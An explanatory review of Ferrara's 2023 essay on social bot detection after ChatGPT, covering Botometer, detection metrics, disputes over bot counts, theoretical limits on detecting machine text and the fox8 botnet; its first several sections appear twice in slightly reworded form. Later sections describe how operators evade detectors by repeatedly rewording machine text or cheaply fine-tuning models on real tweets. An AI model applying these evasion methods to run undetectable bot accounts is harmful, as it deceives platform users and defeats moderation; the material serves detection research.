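# Emilio Ferrara's "Social Bot Detection in the Age of ChatGPT"

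## Bot detection before ChatGPT and the origin of the essay

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. Many are harmless, such as those that repost headlines or answer customers' questions for a company. Others pose as people to promote a candidate or a stock, or to smear an opponent, and one operator can run thousands of them together as a botnet. Computer scientists have been building programs to find such accounts since about 2010. Many of these programs analyze what an account writes, among other things. This made sense for years because bots often repeated themselves or copied from a handful of sources.

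*Social Bot Detection in the Age of ChatGPT* (2023) is an essay on how bot detection changes once software can write fluently. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, published it in the online journal *First Monday* about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and can write on request. Ferrara argues that they weaken detectors that depend on text. He also sees uses for them in detection and proposes a research agenda.

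Researchers define "social bot" differently, and some of their disagreements come from this. The definition above follows Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, who prefer it because automation is a more objective criterion than intent. An older definition, from Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, adds that the software interacts with people and tries to emulate, and possibly alter, their behaviour. Read strictly, the older definition would exclude a newspaper's automatic headline feed, though Ferrara and his co-authors count such feeds as harmless bots.

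### From rules to neural networks

The earliest detectors Ferrara describes were hand-written rules. A rule might flag any account that posts more than a certain number of times an hour, or one that follows far more accounts than follow it back. Such rules are easy to apply and understand, but a bot operator can evade them by posting less, and they can mistakenly flag an enthusiastic human.

The next method was the classifier, a program that takes accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" and finds the combination of measurements that best separates the two groups. One widely used collection of labelled accounts came from a trap that James Caverlee's team at Texas A&M University set in 2011. The team created Twitter accounts that posted gibberish, expecting that no human would want to follow them. Thousands of accounts followed them anyway, and after inspecting these followers, the team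 concluded that they were bots following strangers at random.

Ferrara and colleagues list the measurements that such systems use. The main kinds, with an example of each, are:

- profile data, such as the date on which someone created the account (bot accounts tend to be newer);
- timing, such as the average gap between two consecutive posts;
- text, such as how often verbs, nouns and adverbs occur in the posts;
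- network, such as how densely the accounts that retweet one another are connected.

Neural networks reduced the need to choose measurements by hand because they can extract patterns from raw text or activity sequences. In 2018, Sneha Kudugunta and Ferrara used one to detect Twitter bots. Their network reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Other groups fed the connections between accounts into neural networks built for graphs, or took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further to recognise bots.

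In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, Cresci (2020) sorted 236 detectors published since 2010 and found that rule-based ones had received very little attention and most early systems were already classifiers. The larger change he found was from scoring one account at a time to analysing groups. Some teams began to look at groups in 2012 or 2013, and by 2018 new group detectors outnumbered new single-account ones. Teams made this change because bots had improved. In one experiment, technically adept social media users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Accounts under one operator share a goal and often a schedule, so a botnet can leave traces that no single member does. One system writes out each account's actions as a string of characters and searches for long sequences that many accounts share. In Cresci's survey, every detector that used only text was still a classifier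 that examined accounts individually.

### Botometer and how to measure a detector

The best-known detector is Botometer, which Ferrara helped to build at Indiana University. It opened to the public in 2014 under the name *Bot or Not?*, and researchers used it on Twitter until the company ended free access to its data in 2023. Botometer computes more than 1,000 measurements for an account, covering all the kinds of evidence above along with the sentiment of the posts. It passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The output is a score between 0 and 1, and a researcher who wants a yes or no has to pick a threshold, most often 0.5. Botometer failed on accounts that posted text written by ChatGPT.

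Its first version was trained on about 15,000 bots from the Texas A&M trap and 15,000 humans, and reached an AUROC of 0.95. This means that a randomly chosen bot from the test data scores higher than a randomly chosen human 95% of the time. AUROC summarizes how well the scores rank accounts, but it does not measure how many of the accounts above a threshold are bots.

Recall is the share of bots that a detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and ranges from 0 to 1. The base rate is the share of bots among the accounts examined. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) supply realistic values in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They collected Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts that they treated as known bots or known humans,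 including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and weighted the data so that 15% were bots. At a strict threshold of 0.76, precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2.

In a sample of 1,000 accounts that includes 150 bots, a detector with these values flags 30 bots and 21 humans. It misses the other 120 bots, and its F1 score is about 0.30. If only 50 of the 1,000 accounts were bots, the same detector would catch 10 of them and wrongly flag about 23 of the 950 humans, so its precision would fall from 59% to about 30%. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report 51 bots in the first sample, which has 150, and 33 in the second, which has 50.

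### The essay and its place in Ferrara's work

By 2023, Ferrara had been writing about bots for most of a decade. *The Rise of Social Bots*, which reached a wide readership through *Communications of the ACM* in 2016, described the threat and the methods of detection. In it, he and his co-authors predicted an arms race like the earlier one over spam and admitted that nobody knew how many bots existed. Later that year, he and Alessandro Bessi estimated the number of bots in the Twitter debate about the US presidential election. In December 2022, he published a survey of spam and false accounts on Twitter in *First Monday*, where he had published before. Elon Musk and Twitter had publicly disputed how many of its accounts were bots that year.

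*First Monday* received the ChatGPT essay on 15 April 2023 and, after one revision, accepted it on 25 May for the June issue. Ferrara also posted it to the preprint server arXiv. He calls it a viewpoint paper. It contains no new experiments, so its claims depend on the studies he cites and on what others have found since.

Ferrara describes four challenges: more convincing machine-written content, deliberate evasion, the scale and speed of platforms, and ethics and privacy. He then describes seven opportunities, which range from combining several detection methods to training detectors on simulated people. After case studies of elections, disinformation and financial fraud, the essay closes with seven directions for research, including detection across platforms, in languages with little training data, and without exposing users' private data.

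### The case studies and the dispute over bot counts

The case studies are meant to show that bots matter and that detectors can find them. They cover bots in the Brexit referendum, the 2017 French presidential election and the 2017 Catalan independence vote, as well as bots that promote cryptocurrencies so that their operators can sell at the peak price. The most prominent figure comes from the 2016 US election, where, Ferrara writes, bots produced about one-fifth of the conversation.

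That number comes from *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016), a study of 20.7 million tweets by nearly 2.8 million accounts. Limits on Twitter's data service kept Bessi and Ferrara from scoring every account, so they ran the 50,000 most active through Botometer (then called BotOrNot) with a threshold of 0.5. It flagged 7,183 accounts, which had posted 2.3 million tweets. Extrapolating to the other accounts, they estimated a total of roughly 400,000 bots and 3.8 million bot tweets, or 19% of all the tweets collected. Even if every flag was correct, the flagged accounts posted about 11% of the tweets, and the rest of the estimate is extrapolated from the most active 2% of users. Botometer treats heavy posting as one sign of a bot, so the extrapolation is probably too high.

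Critics also doubt that the accounts flagged as bots really are bots. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) report that when they ran members of the US Congress through Botometer in April 2018, it scored 47% of them above 0.5. A year later the figure was 0.4%, and they suspect the developers had added these accounts to the training data as humans. They also repeated a German study that had classified 9.9% of political parties' followers as bots. Using the same threshold about 20 months later, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand, chosen at even intervals from a list ordered by score, and found no social bots.

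Their deeper objection is that counting bots with a threshold is circular. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible calls an account a bot when

p(bot) × p(x | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) × p(x | human),

where x stands for the account's measurements and p(bot) for the base rate. To decide about any one account, the classifier therefore needs an assumption about how common bots are, and moving the threshold amounts to changing that assumption. But how common bots are is what the researcher set out to learn. The circle would do little harm if bots and humans had clearly separate scores. They overlap a good deal.

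Cresci and colleagues replied on behalf of the field. They have a stake in the dispute, since two of them, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, worked on Botometer, but several of their points are good. Gallwitz and Kreil counted as human some accounts that automatically post news headlines or copy posts from other services, which are bots under a definition that includes partial automation. They left suspended accounts out of the German check, although one would expect to find bots there. They also used a different version of the tool from the original study, so the jump from 9.9% to 51.8% may reflect the software as much as the method. Finally, Gallwitz and Kreil dismissed the whole field after testing a single detector, when many others, including the group-based ones, work differently.

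Other parts of the reply are weaker. Cresci and colleagues object that the German check covered only 0.04% of the flagged accounts, but a sample's size matters far more than the fraction it represents. If the labels were right, finding no bots in 109 evenly spaced accounts would suggest that bots made up less than about 3% of those flagged, but whether they were right is the real issue. Cresci and colleagues also argue that politicians make an unfair test because staff usually run their accounts through dedicated software. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already looked into something similar when they examined by hand all 27 politicians whom Botometer had scored above 0.76. They found automation in one, a member who forwarded her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

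The two sides disagree less about practice than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues want researchers to try several thresholds, check a sample of flagged accounts by hand, and publish the accounts and scores. They say bot detection is nowhere near solved. The election study meets these standards poorly. Bessi and Ferrara reported results for one threshold, arguing from the spread of scores that a higher one would change little. They manually checked the few hundred highest-scoring accounts, and they describe this as a search for organisations that the tool had mistaken for bots. I would not conclude from this that the election had few bots.

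## Bot detection before ChatGPT and the origin of the essay

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Many are harmless, such as those that repost headlines or answer customers' questions for a company. Others pose as people to promote a candidate, smear an opponent or talk up a stock, and one operator can run thousands of them together as a botnet. Computer scientists have been building programs to find such accounts since about 2010. Many of these programs examine what an account writes, among other things, which was sensible for years because bots often repeated themselves or copied from a few sources.

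Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, published the essay *Social Bot Detection in the Age of ChatGPT* in the online journal *First Monday* in 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argues that large language models (such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write fluently on request) weaken detectors that depend on text. He also sees uses for the same models in detection and proposes a research agenda.

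Researchers define "social bot" differently, which causes some of their disagreements. The definition above follows Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), who prefer it in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* because automation is a more objective criterion than intent. An older definition, from Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014) in *The Rise of Social Bots*, adds that the software interacts with people and tries to emulate, and possibly alter, their behaviour. Read strictly, the older definition would exclude a newspaper's automatic headline feed, though Ferrara and his co-authors count such feeds as harmless bots.

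### From rules to neural networks

The earliest detectors Ferrara describes were hand-written rules. A rule might flag any account that posts more than a certain number of times an hour, or one that follows far more accounts than follow it back. Such rules are easy to run and understand, but an operator can evade them by posting less, and they can wrongly flag an enthusiastic human.

The next method was the classifier, a program that takes accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" and works out which combination of measurements best separates the two groups. One much-used set of labelled accounts came from a trap that James Caverlee's team at Texas A&M University reported in 2011. The team had created Twitter accounts that posted gibberish, on the theory that no human would want to follow them. Many accounts did, and according to Ferrara and colleagues, a closer look showed that these were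 bots following strangers at random.

The measurements that such systems use fall into a few main kinds:

- profile data, such as the date on which someone created the account (bot accounts tend to be newer);
- timing, such as the average gap between two consecutive posts;
- text, such as how often verbs, nouns and adverbs occur in the posts;
- network, such as how densely the accounts that retweet one another are connected.

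Neural networks reduced the need to choose measurements by hand because they can extract patterns from raw text or sequences of activity. In 2018, Sneha Kudugunta and Ferrara used one to detect Twitter bots that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Other groups used networks designed for graphs to analyse the connections between accounts, or took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further to recognise bots.

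This sequence simplifies the history. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, sorted 236 detectors published since 2010 and found that rule-based ones had received very little attention; most early systems were already classifiers. He found a larger change in the unit of analysis, which was at first the single account. From 2012 or 2013 some teams began to look at groups of accounts, and in 2018 new group detectors outnumbered new single-account ones for the first time. They changed their approach because bots had improved. In one experiment, technically adept social media users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Accounts under one operator, however, share a goal and often a schedule, so a botnet can show patterns that no single account does. One system writes out each account's actions as a string of characters and searches for long substrings that many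 accounts share. In Cresci's survey, every detector that used only text was still a classifier that examined accounts individually.

### Botometer and how to measure a detector

The best-known detector is Botometer, which Ferrara helped build at Indiana University. It opened to the public in 2014 under the name *Bot or Not?*, and researchers used it on Twitter until the company ended free access to its data in 2023. Botometer computes more than 1,000 measurements for an account, covering all the kinds of evidence above along with the sentiment of the posts. It passes them to a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. The output is a score between 0 and 1, so a researcher who wants a yes or no has to pick a threshold, most often 0.5. Botometer also failed on accounts whose posts ChatGPT wrote.

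Its first version learned from about 15,000 humans and 15,000 bots, with the bots taken from the Texas A&M trap. It reached an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a bot drawn at random from the test data scores higher than a randomly drawn human 95% of the time. AUROC is a fair summary of how well the scores rank accounts, but researchers need other measures to determine how many of the accounts above a threshold are bots.

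Recall is the share of actual bots that a detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are actually bots. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and ranges from 0 to 1. The base rate is the share of bots among all the accounts examined. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) provide realistic values in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They collected Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts that they treated as known bots or humans, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and weighted the data so that 15% were bots. At a strict threshold of 0.76, precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2.

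In a sample of 1,000 accounts that includes 150 bots, a detector with these values flags 30 bots and 21 humans. It misses the other 120 bots, and its F1 score is about 0.30. If only 50 of the 1,000 accounts were bots, the same detector would catch 10 of them and wrongly flag about 23 of the 950 humans, so its precision would fall from 59% to about 30%. A researcher who simply counted flags would report 51 bots in the first sample, which has 150, and about 33 in the second, which has 50.

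### The essay and its place in Ferrara's work

By 2023, Ferrara had been writing about bots for most of a decade. *The Rise of Social Bots*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2016, described the threat and the methods of detection. He and his co-authors expected an arms race like the earlier one over spam, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how many bots existed. Later in 2016, he and Alessandro Bessi estimated the number of bots in the Twitter debate about the US presidential election. In December 2022, he published a survey of spam and false accounts on Twitter in *First Monday*. Elon Musk and the company had fought publicly that year over how many of its accounts were bots.

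*First Monday* received the ChatGPT essay on 15 April 2023 and accepted it on 25 May, after one revision, for its June issue. Ferrara also posted it to the preprint server arXiv. He calls it a viewpoint paper, and it contains no new experiments, so whether its claims hold depends on the studies he cites and on what others have found since.

Ferrara first describes four challenges: more convincing machine-written content, deliberate evasion, the scale and speed of platforms, and ethics and privacy. He then describes seven opportunities, which range from combining several detection methods to training detectors on simulated people. After case studies of elections, disinformation and financial fraud, he closes with seven directions for research, including detection across platforms, in languages with little training data, and without exposing users' private data.

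### The case studies and the dispute over bot counts

Ferrara uses the case studies to show that bots matter and that detectors can find them. They cover bots in the Brexit referendum, in the 2017 French presidential election and Catalan independence vote, and in cryptocurrency promotion, where operators use them to raise prices and sell at the peak. The most prominent figure is Ferrara's claim that bots produced about one-fifth of the entire conversation about the 2016 US election.

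He takes it from Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, who collected 20.7 million tweets by nearly 2.8 million accounts. Limits on Twitter's data service kept them from scoring every account, so they ran the 50,000 most active through Botometer (then called BotOrNot) with a threshold of 0.5. It flagged 7,183 accounts, which had posted 2.3 million tweets. Extrapolating to the remaining accounts gave them roughly 400,000 bots and 3.8 million bot tweets, or 19% of the total. Even if every flag was correct, they traced only about 11% of the tweets to bots directly, and they extrapolated the rest from the most active 2% of users. Botometer treats heavy posting as one sign of a bot, so the extrapolated figures are probably too high.

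Critics also doubt that the flagged accounts are bots. For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) ran members of the US Congress through Botometer in April 2018, and it scored 47% of them above 0.5. A year later the figure was 0.4%, which they suggest may be because the developers had added these accounts to the training data as humans. They point out that Caverlee's team had called the accounts in its trap "content polluters" and had not claimed that they were automated. They also repeated a German study that had classed 9.9% of political parties' followers as bots. Using the same threshold 20 months later, they got 51.8%. They then inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand, spaced evenly down the list of scores, and found no social bots.

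Their deeper objection is that counting bots with a threshold is circular. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible calls an account a bot when

p(bot) × p(x | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) × p(x | human),

where x stands for the account's measurements and p(bot) for the base rate. To decide about any one account, the classifier therefore needs an assumption about how common bots are, and moving the threshold amounts to changing that assumption. But how common bots are is what the researcher set out to learn. The circle would do little harm if bots and humans had clearly separate scores. They overlap a good deal.

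Cresci and colleagues replied on behalf of the field. Two of them, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, worked on Botometer, so they are not disinterested, but several of their points are good. Gallwitz and Kreil counted as human some accounts that automatically post news headlines or copy posts from other services, which are bots under a definition that includes partial automation. They ignored suspended accounts, where one would expect to find bots. They also used a different version of the tool than the original German study did, so the jump from 9.9% to 51.8% may reflect the software as much as the method. Finally, they dismissed the whole field after testing a single detector, though many others, including the group-based ones, work differently.

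Other parts of the reply are weaker. Cresci and colleagues object that the German check covered only 0.04% of the accounts, but the size of a sample matters far more than the fraction it represents. The main issue is whether the labels were right. If they were, finding no bots in 109 evenly spaced accounts would suggest that bots made up less than about 3% of those flagged. They also argue that politicians make an unfair test because staff usually run their accounts through dedicated software. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already looked into a similar possibility by examining by hand all 27 politicians whom Botometer had scored above 0.76. They found automation in one, who forwarded her Facebook posts to Twitter, and most of the others were inactive.

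The two sides disagree less about practice than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues describe bot detection as nowhere near solved, and want researchers to try several thresholds, check a sample of flagged accounts by hand, and publish the accounts and scores. The election study does poorly by these standards. Bessi and Ferrara reported results for one threshold, arguing from the spread of scores that a higher one would change little. They manually checked only the few hundred highest-scoring accounts, and describe this as a search for organisations that the tool had mistaken for bots. Many bots may still have been active in the election, but the "one-fifth" figure estimates the share of tweets from accounts that score above 0.5, which is different from the share posted by bots. Ferrara repeats the figure in 2023 without that qualification. Elsewhere in the essay he warns that false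 positives can lead to innocent users losing their accounts, but he cites neither critique.

A second claim in the case studies is wrong. Ferrara writes that false news spread faster and more widely than true news partly because of social bots, citing a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They found that bots spread true and false news alike, and that the difference came from people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser summarise the result likewise, and Cresci and colleagues list the study among the evidence against a leading role for bots in disinformation. However, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral also used Botometer to identify bots, so their result does not cleanly refute the bot researchers. Other studies, including some in Ferrara's case studies, found that bots did amplify dubious content, and Cresci and colleagues conclude that the field has no consensus on how much influence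 bots have.

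## The argument that language models defeat content-based detectors

Ferrara notes that early bots posted repetitive text, which a detector could catch by measuring how varied an account's posts were. A large language model can write a different post every time and fit each one to the conversation. This removes the clues that these detectors look for, and Ferrara concludes that content-based detectors "may struggle" to tell human text from machine text.

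The old clues do disappear this way. But the conclusion also requires that language models leave few new clues, since a post can be varied and relevant and still be recognisably machine-written. Ferrara supports this second claim mainly with two studies from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT.

### The evidence from 2019

GLTR helps readers spot generated text. It runs a language model over a passage and records how highly the model ranked each word among all possible next words. Programs that generate text mostly pick from the top of these rankings, because text drawn from further down tends to lose coherence. People choose unlikely words more often. GLTR colours a word green if it was among the model's top ten predictions, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower, so machine text comes out mostly green and yellow.

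Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) tested GLTR, a tool that colours each word in a text by its rank among a language model's predictions, on 35 students in a university class on language processing. The students had 90 seconds to decide which of five texts were real. They were right 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them. A simple classifier that used only the rankings reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.63 for one that used word counts. Ferrara cites the study as evidence that generated text is hard to recognise "even for expert annotators". However, the readers were students, and the main finding was that simple statistics exposed much of the text that had fooled them. Without the colours, the students judged 51% of the texts by GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to be real, but 69% of those by the *Washington Post*'s less advanced automatic system for local sports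 and election results.

Grover, the subject of the other study, is a language model that writes a whole news article from a headline and a few other details. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had it rewrite articles from propaganda sites, and readers found the new versions slightly more trustworthy than the originals (2.42 against 2.19 out of 3). The team also trained several detectors on 5,000 of Grover's articles. The best detector built from another language model was 73% accurate, and one built from Grover was 92% accurate. Accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the Grover detector and rose above 98% when the detector was larger. Detectors trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the generator did little better than chance, though adding articles from a smaller version of Grover raised accuracy to about 78%.

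Ferrara mistakenly describes the paper by Zellers and colleagues as research on generating and detecting "fake accounts". It covers only news articles, and Zellers and colleagues list machine-written comments and conversational agents among the threats that others should study. Ferrara also presents the paper as a demonstration that machine text evades automatic classifiers, but he omits that its best detector reached 92% accuracy.

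The two studies support a narrower claim than Ferrara's. They found that readers are bad at identifying machine text without help, and that a detector can do well if it resembles the generator. Ferrara extends this to ChatGPT by saying that later models have "presumably" narrowed the gap between human and machine text, which was a reasonable guess. He could have made a better argument from text length, because these studies used news articles and paragraphs, while a bot may write twenty words at a time.

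Zellers and colleagues calculate how detection depends on the length of a text. To keep its text coherent, Grover discards the least likely words at each step, for instance those that make up the last 4% of probability, but people sometimes use such words. If a human writer has a 96% chance of avoiding them at each step, the chance of avoiding them for n words in a row is 0.96ⁿ, which is about 44% for 20 words and about 1 in 200,000 for 300 words. A detector with access to the generator's probabilities could therefore classify an article with near certainty but a tweet with little confidence.

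Ferrara's remedies fit this argument poorly. In the abstract, he favours looking for signs of coordination in how accounts behave and connect, but in the sections on language models he mostly proposes better text detectors. He suggests looking for traces that a particular model leaves in its output, training language models on human and machine text, and borrowing forensic methods from the detection of faked images. Even against bots that imitate human behaviour, he mentions two methods of analysing text, sentiment analysis and topic modelling. He also recommends combining methods, so his proposals are compatible with the argument if text is one clue among several. But if language models keep getting better at imitating human writing, as he presumes, each new text detector will work only for a short time.

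### How well any text detector can do

In March and April 2023, while Ferrara was finishing the essay, two groups based at the University of Maryland published mathematical results on this question. He cites neither. Both groups start from the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest gap that any test could achieve between the share of machine texts it labels "machine" and the share of human texts it wrongly labels "machine". It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do and 1 if no text could come from both.

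A detector's true-positive rate can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. AUROC, the ranking measure quoted for Botometer, is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second. If the curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal, there is a limit to the area beneath it. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

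AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.68, where random guessing scores 0.5. If the detector is allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, it will catch at most 21% of machine texts.

The bound does not determine how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2 and found that it fell with size, but they had to merge the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation possible, and they concede that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate. Their experiments on evasion give more direct evidence. They had a second model reword machine-written news passages, repeatedly if necessary, and the AUROC of one statistical detector fell from 0.965 to 0.252, which is worse than guessing. Rewording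 slightly lowers the quality of the text, which they expect an operator to accept more readily for a social media post than for a news article.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object that it applies to a single sample. Their example is a Twitter account, from which a detector can collect many posts and combine evidence that may be weak in each one. For n independent posts, the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows at least in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post. If a better model halves that distance, a detector needs about four times as many posts, which a busy account may have. In one experiment with news and encyclopedia passages, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received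 two passages from the same source instead of one.

So a detector may be able to identify an account from its posts even when the text is too fluent to identify any single post. It is less clear how much this helps in practice. The best possible detector would require exact knowledge of how people and the model write, which nobody has. The basic result also treats posts as independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend it to related posts, though more of them are then needed, but one person's posts can all share the same misleading style. Someone who writes blandly, or in a second language, does so in every post. If a detector misclassifies that style as a machine's, more posts will only increase its confidence in the error.

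### The fox8 botnet

A test on real bots followed within weeks of the essay. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT tended to use when it refused a request, and found it in tweets by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters looked like people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites and concluded that they belonged to one botnet, which mainly promoted cryptocurrency. Its operator had apparently let the software post whatever ChatGPT returned, including refusals.

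They compared the bots with 1,140 human accounts whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT. Botometer's recall was close to zero. This fits Ferrara's argument but does not show that the text caused the failure, because Botometer also measures many other things. Most of the bot accounts were more than seven years old. They had profile descriptions and stolen selfies, and they mixed original posts, replies and reposts in plausible proportions. Any of these features could have misled the tool.

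LLM-text classifiers, which judge the text alone, are a better test of the argument. The commercial classifier GPTZero gave near-zero probabilities of machine authorship even to tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. OpenAI's own classifier also failed when Yang and Menczer joined each account's tweets into one long text. It did better when they scored each tweet separately and averaged the scores. The average was 57.7 out of 100 for the bots and 48.6 for the humans, and a threshold of 52.7 gave an F1 score of 0.84.

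The F1 score of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. Half the accounts in the comparison were bots, so labeling every account a bot would have scored 0.67. Yang and Menczer also chose the threshold that maximized F1 on these same accounts. The humans' averages varied much more than the bots' did, and many of them were above the threshold. If the classifier caught nearly all the bots, its F1 score implies that it also flagged roughly a third of the humans.

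Yang and Menczer then tried the method on 1,986 accounts drawn from a random sample of tweets in May 2023. It flagged 815 of them, or 41%. If 1% of the accounts, about 20, were bots using a language model, at most 20 of the 815 flags, or about 2.5%, would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, at least a fifth of the accounts would have to be such bots, and Yang and Menczer believed that they were still rare. When they inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few seemed suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets in English. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60. Accounts with at least four usable tweets scored no higher than the known humans, so part of the problem was a lack of text.

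The bots were much easier to spot as a group than individually. Each bot followed about 13 of the others and was followed by about as many, whereas ordinary follower counts are very uneven. A pair of bots was about twelve times as likely to be linked by a reply as a pair of accounts from a comparison group that had also tweeted the ChatGPT phrase. The three websites shared an IP address and were all registered on 8 or 9 February 2023.

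Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination patterns can expose these accounts, which would support the approach in Ferrara's abstract. However, they described the patterns after finding the group, and did not test whether a coordination detector could pick the bots out of a mixed set of accounts. The shared links are not independent evidence, because they were the criterion for including an account. The first lead also came from the text, in a stock phrase the operator had failed to filter out. Yang and Menczer expected later operators to add such a filter or switch to open models without safeguards, and they thought bots might eventually become autonomous agents. It is also unclear how much harm this botnet did, since its accounts had 74 followers on average, many of them other bots, and nobody measured whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

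### Tests on short posts in 2025 and 2026

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, looked at what a moderately skilled operator could do. They generated about 505,000 posts on 11 contested topics, such as abortion and Brexit, with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. Under ideal conditions, a detector trained on output from the same model reached up to 99% accuracy. GPT-4o, for example, wrote longer posts than people do and used far more emojis. The team then trained the models further on 800 or 2,000 real tweets, which took at most three hours and cost no more than $26 per model. After that, the differences in length and emoji use nearly disappeared, as did most of the others they had measured.

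Detection became much less accurate even under ideal conditions, and ready-made detectors without access to the new models did particularly badly. People also did poorly, judging posts from the further-trained GPT-4o with 54% accuracy in a study with 250 participants. These results support Ferrara's prediction better than anything he cites, but they also qualify it, because machine text can still be easy to recognise for a defender who knows which model wrote it. An operator therefore has good reason to keep the model secret.

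One response is to train detectors on generated imitations of real users. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open models impersonate Reddit and Telegram users. Each model received a discussion and a short description of the user, sometimes with the user's replies in similar discussions, and wrote a message to replace the real one. The team trained detectors on the resulting pairs of real and generated messages in 17 languages. On new messages of the same kind, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.97. On single posts from the fox8 data, the new detectors scored about 0.72, while older methods scored between 0.54 and 0.62.

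The bound from Sadasivan and colleagues also gives the minimum TV for any score a detector achieves. A score of 0.97 requires a TV of at least 0.75, so these models still wrote quite differently from the people they impersonated. For the fox8 posts, 0.72 implies a TV of at least 0.25, so the older detectors were missing a difference that existed. But some of that difference may have little to do with who wrote the posts, because the human tweets in the fox8 data are years older than the bots' and less often about cryptocurrency.

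An AUROC of 0.72 is too low to justify acting on a single post. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore average the scores of each account's posts. They report high accuracy in finding AI-run accounts, which fits the theory that detection improves with more samples. The base rate remains an obstacle. If 1% of accounts are bots, even a detector that catches all of them will be wrong in more than half its flags once it flags more than about 1% of humans.

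The growing everyday use of language models also makes content-based detection harder. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of short posts about disasters, includes messages that a person wrote and a model only proofread. An LLM-text classifier may label such a message machine-written even though it came from a person with something urgent to report. The classifier can also miss a bot that only reposts what people have written, because that text is not machine-generated.

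## Language models and simulated people as tools for detection

A detector that learns from examples needs accounts already labelled as bots or humans. Labelling is slow, people dispute the labels, and the examples go out of date as bots change. Ferrara proposes two ways language models could ease the shortage of labelled accounts. One is to adapt an existing language model to bot detection, which should take far fewer labelled accounts than training a detector from scratch. The other is to have language models play the users of a simulated social network, where the researcher assigns the roles and so knows which accounts are bots.

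### Learning from a thousand accounts

Transfer learning means reusing what a model has learned from one task in another. A language model has already learned a great deal about ordinary writing, so researchers can fine-tune it (continue its training) on a small set of labelled accounts, and it mainly has to learn how bots differ from people. Ferrara expects this to improve accuracy and reduce the number of labelled accounts needed. He also expects it to help with domain shift, where the accounts a detector is used on differ from those it was trained on.

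In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of bot detection with ChatGPT-generation models. They described each account in five text versions: its profile data, its posts, both together, and two versions that added the accounts it follows and its followers. They used one predictor per version and classified the account by majority vote. They tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT on two collections of labelled Twitter accounts, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, and compared the results with those of nine existing detectors.

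Without fine-tuning, the models did poorly. With 16 labelled examples in its prompt, ChatGPT was right about 57% of the time on TwiBot-20 when it judged posts alone. Fine-tuning on 1,000 accounts raised this to 77%, and a vote among all five predictors reached 90%. In relative terms, the combined detector's F1 score was 2.6% higher than that of the best existing detector on TwiBot-20 and 9.1% higher on TwiBot-22, where it rose from 0.726 to 0.792. The existing detectors were trained on many more labelled accounts, about 8,000 for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22.

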